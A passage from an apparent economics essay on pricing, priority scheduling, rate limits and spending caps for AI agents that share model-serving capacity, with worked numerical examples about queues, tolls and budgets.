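The theory also assumes that delays along a route add up. This is true of calls made one after another, but an agent may send several at once and wait for the slowest. On the example server, one call takes 0.5 seconds on average, and the slower of two independent calls averages 0.75 seconds. Delaying a call doesn't delay the task if another call finishes later anyway. An agent that knows which calls hold up its task can pay for speed on those and use a cheap, slow service for the rest.

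#### Different end points and jobs that can wait

Agents' tasks end at different places: one needs only a search tool, while another goes on to a coding model and a test machine. Tolls could therefore fail as they did in the five-group network. Letting one group wait before joining a queue solved the problem there, and many computing jobs can also wait. A provider that sells an eight-hour window can choose when to start each job, an advantage that road traffic lacks, though waiting may not be enough in every network.

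Real-time work doesn't have this flexibility. A customer-service agent can't hold a question until the queue clears, and the later steps of a task can start only when the earlier ones have finished.

#### Scheduling that is not first-in, first-out

Priority services deliberately break the first-in, first-out order of a Vickrey queue, so the results for dynamic flows don't carry over directly.

Harks and Schwarz's general theorem still applies when loads are steady. Priority and ordinary service count as two resources, each with a delay that depends on the load on both. If every job must use one or the other, any target split is minimal, because taking jobs off one service adds them to the other. Anonymous prices can therefore support any split. In the example, any premium from 0.27 to 1.07 supports the right split. The theorem doesn't rule out other equilibria, such as the one in which everybody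 pays.

A scheduler may also reorder jobs as they age, instead of giving each class a fixed rank. *Price and Service Discrimination in Queuing Systems* shows that suitable prices lead customers to the right grade of service under such a scheduler. The result requires that all jobs take equally long on average and that each customer accounts for a very small share of demand. A company that runs thousands of agents doesn't meet the second condition.

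#### Hard limits

Providers also cap how much each customer can send. Anthropic's *Rate limits* says that its limits apply to a whole organisation and that it may enforce them over short intervals, so 60 requests a minute can mean one a second. An agent whose organisation has reached its limit can't send more requests when the price falls, and an organisation with no urgent work can't pass its unused allowance to one that has some.

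Naor's cap on the queue works as well as a toll when all jobs are alike, but worse when they differ. Suppose a model can take 4 jobs a second, and 4 jobs worth $2 and 4 worth $0.50 arrive each second. A cap that refuses half of them at random accepts jobs worth an average of $5 a second, whereas any price between $0.50 and $2 leaves jobs worth $8. Programs also tend to retry refused requests automatically, so some of them arrive again the next second.

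Learning agents may all rush to whatever was cheap a moment ago, and limits help with this problem, which prices can make worse. OpenAI advises Fast customers who have reached a million input tokens a minute to raise their traffic by at most 50% every 15 minutes. If their traffic grows faster, OpenAI may serve it at standard speed. At the advised pace, a tenfold increase takes about an hour and a half. Since September 2026, OpenAI's systems have also returned different errors for traffic that rises too quickly and for an overloaded model, according to its *Changelog* (2026). An agent can use the difference to decide whether to slow down or try another model.

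### When a budget does not match the task

In the theory, an agent pays to save time whenever the time is worth more than the price. Many AI agents instead have instructions to finish as quickly as possible within a budget, so they pay for speed until the money runs out. If priority costs 0.40 per job and an agent has 20 to spend on 100 jobs, it buys priority for 50 of them. With twice the money, it buys priority for all 100. An observer applying the theory would conclude that the agent's time had become more valuable, although its tasks were the same.

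Prices can then do more harm than having no priority. Suppose the agents whose jobs can wait on the example server have plenty of money and nothing else to spend it on, while the agents with urgent jobs can't afford the premium. The jobs that can wait go first, and the total cost of delay is 6.6 per second, compared with 5 in first-in, first-out order and 3.4 if the urgent jobs went first. Raising the premium helps only if the agents whose jobs can wait run out of money or have a better use for it.

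A market in which agents resold their places would have the same limitation, because an agent that values a place more can buy it only if it has enough money. A priority place is worth 0.27 to a patient agent and 1.07 to an urgent one, so both would gain from a sale at any price in between. But if the urgent agent has only 0.20 left, it can't buy the place, because the patient agent won't sell for less than 0.27.

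Spending controls widen the gap between what an agent can spend and what its work is worth. In July 2026, OpenAI introduced monthly caps that make further requests fail once a customer has spent a set amount. An agent that spends $50 a day under a cap of $1,000 stops after 20 days, whatever it is working on. Since October, organisations have also been able to choose which speeds a project may use, so an agent may be unable to buy Fast service even for a request that needs it. Both controls are sensible protection against a runaway agent, but the provider can't learn from them which work is urgent.

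A task's worth is also different from its urgency. A nightly analysis may be worth $1,000 and lose nothing by running at 3 a.m., whereas a suggested line of code is worth a fraction of a cent and is useless after a few seconds. These tasks don't fit the assumption in the 2016 study of priority pricing that a customer's cost of waiting is proportional to the value it places on the service. An agent needs both the value of its task, to decide whether to run it, and the cost of an hour's delay, to decide how fast.

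A company that owns all the agents on a machine can assign each task a cost of delay, charge internal tolls and return the money to its teams, keeping the budget only as a safety limit. Teams would still have a reason to exaggerate their costs of delay unless the tolls came out of money they could spend on something else. Language-model agents would also have to apply the assigned cost consistently. It is uncertain whether they would, because the amount they would pay to save a minute on a toll road depended on which other roads were available.

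Naor's argument for tolls covers this case of a single owner. It also covers separate customers, but only if we assume that their gains are comparable and can be added together and redistributed. That assumption is much stronger when the customers are different companies. If a hospital and a trading firm bid for the same second of computing time, the trading firm may bid more because a delay would harm it more or simply because it has more money, and the price would be the same in either case.
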